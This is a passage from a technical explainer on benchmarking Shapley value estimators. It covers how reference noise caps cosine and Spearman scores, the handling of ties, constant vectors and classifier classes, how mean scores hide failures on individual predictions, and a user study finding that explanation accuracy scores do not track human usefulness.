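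Which estimator performs best can depend on the choice of games. Across the 100 games in *shapiq*, KernelSHAP and related estimators did best at explaining individual predictions, while estimators that group coalitions by size did best at data valuation, probably because the amount of training data directly affects a model's performance. A benchmark should therefore use games similar to those in which people will use the estimator.

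### Noise in the reference

An estimator can get a better score only because the reference has improved. When Alkhatib and colleagues ran KernelSHAP, the reference, with more samples, its values became more similar to ViaSHAP's, which had not changed.

Two reference runs show how much this matters. Suppose that each run is unbiased, that their errors are independent, and that each has an expected squared error of η times the squared length of the exact vector. By the earlier noise formula, each run's cosine similarity to the exact values is about 1 / √(1 + η). For the two runs,

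cos(run 1, run 2) ≈ 1 / (1 + η)

The agreement between the two runs is the square of each run's agreement with the exact values. If the runs have a cosine similarity of 0.96, even a perfect estimator would score only about √0.96, or 0.98, against either run. In the three-feature game, two independent single-order estimates have an average cosine of 0.932. Its square root, 0.965, matches the average cosine between a single-order estimate and the exact values.

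If two estimators score 0.975 and 0.979 when the limit is 0.98, the reference is too noisy to show how accurate either one is. Averaging the two reference runs halves the expected squared error and raises the limit to about 0.99.

The limit for Spearman has no equally simple formula, and near-ties can make it much lower. In the earlier example with one large value and nine small ones, noise of 0.05 in the reference would limit even a perfect estimator to an expected Spearman correlation of 0.61. A low Spearman correlation between two reference runs is a rough sign of this problem.

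This check cannot detect a bias that both runs share. The tested estimator should also not use the same random samples as the reference. Otherwise, their errors would tend to be correlated, and the score could exceed the limit.

### Ties, constant vectors and classes

Reference values that differ only by rounding error should count as tied. If the benchmark uses a wider tolerance, the report should state it.

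Spearman correlation is undefined when either vector is constant. If the benchmark drops every undefined result, an estimator that returns an equal split for its hardest predictions will have those predictions left out of its average. A fairer rule is to drop a prediction for every estimator when the exact Shapley values are all equal, and to score a constant estimate as zero when they are not. The report should also include the number of predictions each case affects.

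For a classifier, Alkhatib and colleagues treat each class as a separate game with its own Shapley values. When there are two classes and their probabilities sum to 1, the Shapley values for one class are the negatives of those for the other. If the estimates are also negatives of each other, both classes get the same cosine similarity and Spearman correlation, so counting them separately only doubles the apparent sample size.

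When a model has many classes, some may have a probability close to zero whatever the features are. Their Shapley values are then tiny and hard to rank, but averaging Spearman correlations over classes gives each of them as much weight as the predicted class. Joining the Shapley values for all classes into one vector lets the classes with large values dominate the cosine similarity. The main score should be for the predicted class unless users will look at every class.

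### How averages hide failures

Suppose a benchmark contains ten predictions, each with exact Shapley values of (4, 3, 2, 1). One estimator returns these values for nine of the predictions and (1, 2, 3, 4) for the tenth. Another returns (4, 2, 3, 1) every time. All the estimates sum to the correct total.

| Score | Mean for both estimators | Worst prediction, first estimator | Worst prediction, second estimator |
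|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.967 | 0.667 | 0.967 |
| Spearman | 0.8 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Squared error | 2 | 20 | 2 |

The two estimators have identical means on all three scores, so adding another score does not help distinguish them. The standard deviation of the Spearman correlations does distinguish them, since it is 0.6 for the first estimator and zero for the second. If these were explanations of loan decisions, the first estimator would reverse the feature ranking for one applicant in ten, while the second would swap the middle two features for every applicant.

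A standard error measures how precisely a benchmark has estimated the mean score, not how much scores vary between predictions. On HELOC, Agarwal and colleagues report SHAP's Spearman correlation with a standard error of 0.01 over 1,000 predictions. Allowing for rounding, the standard deviation could be from 0.16 to 0.47. A histogram or a low percentile, such as the score that 5% of predictions fall below, would be more informative.

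### Reading the two scores together

In the table below, a cosine is high if it is well above the equal split's score and close to the limit set by the reference. A Spearman correlation is high if it is close to its own limit.

| Cosine | Spearman | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The estimate is accurate, apart from a possible error of scale | Relative squared error and the total |
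| High | Low | Near-ties, null features or a few dominant values | The order of pairs whose reference values differ by a meaningful amount |
| Low | High | A constant added to every value, or a distortion that preserves the order | Pearson correlation, which removes a constant, and a plot of estimates against reference values |
| Low | Low | Too few samples, a noisy reference or two different games | More samples, a second reference run and the treatment of missing features |
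| Close to −1 | Close to −1 | Reversed signs, often from explaining the other class of a two-class model | The class and the sign convention |

If the cosine similarity is high but no higher than the equal split's, the Pearson correlation shows whether the estimate gets the differences between features right. These checks work best on individual predictions, because a low average Spearman correlation could come from moderate errors on all predictions or from reversed rankings on a few.

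### Whether a good score means a useful explanation

Close agreement with the reference doesn't show that an explanation helps anyone. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues (April 2026) tested whether common scores for Shapley explanations track how useful the explanations are to people. Their 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews across five datasets covering fraud, credit, income and maternal health.

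In each review, participants saw a model's risk score, usually with an explanation based on one of eight definitions of the Shapley value. The definitions differ in how they fill in missing features. Some reviews had no explanation, for comparison. Participants judged whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear. The analysis adjusted for case difficulty and participant experience.

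The table gives the results as odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means no difference from having no explanation, and for clarity it means average. Top-five precision measures how closely the neural network that produced the explanations matched KernelSHAP values for the same definition.

| Values for missing features | Top-five precision | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
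| Zero | 0.91 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean | 0.87 | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random, from a fixed range | 0.86 | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| From background rows | 0.86 | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| From the background, each feature separately | 0.84 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional on the known features | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| From counterfactual inputs | 0.70 | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| From rows with selected outputs | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

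No definition significantly improved accuracy, but several made participants more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could encourage people to rely too much on a model. But the accuracy results are imprecise. The 95% interval for the highest odds ratio, 1.19, runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit or a small harm is still possible.

None of the quantitative scores tested as predictors was positively associated with clarity or confidence. These scores measured properties such as stability and the effect of removing important features. Sparsity, the concentration of credit on a few features, was associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to understand.

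Across the eight definitions, the Spearman correlation between top-five precision and clarity is −0.89. The definitions produce different explanations even when the estimates are exact, and those that were easiest for the network to learn may have been harder for people to follow. The correlation therefore does not show that errors make explanations clearer.

The study used Spearman correlation only to compare the definitions with each other. It did not test whether cosine similarity or Spearman correlation with reference values predicts usefulness. Testing this would require showing people explanations that use the same definition but have different amounts of estimation error.

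Automatic scores of explanation quality don't always agree with each other. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, found that two of its faithfulness scores were uncorrelated with the rest. Those two also did not reliably distinguish between explanation methods.

A high cosine similarity or Spearman correlation is evidence that an estimator closely matches the direction or ranking, respectively, of the chosen Shapley values. Whether those values make a good explanation depends on how they are defined, how they are displayed and what decision they inform, and finding out requires a study with the people who will use them.
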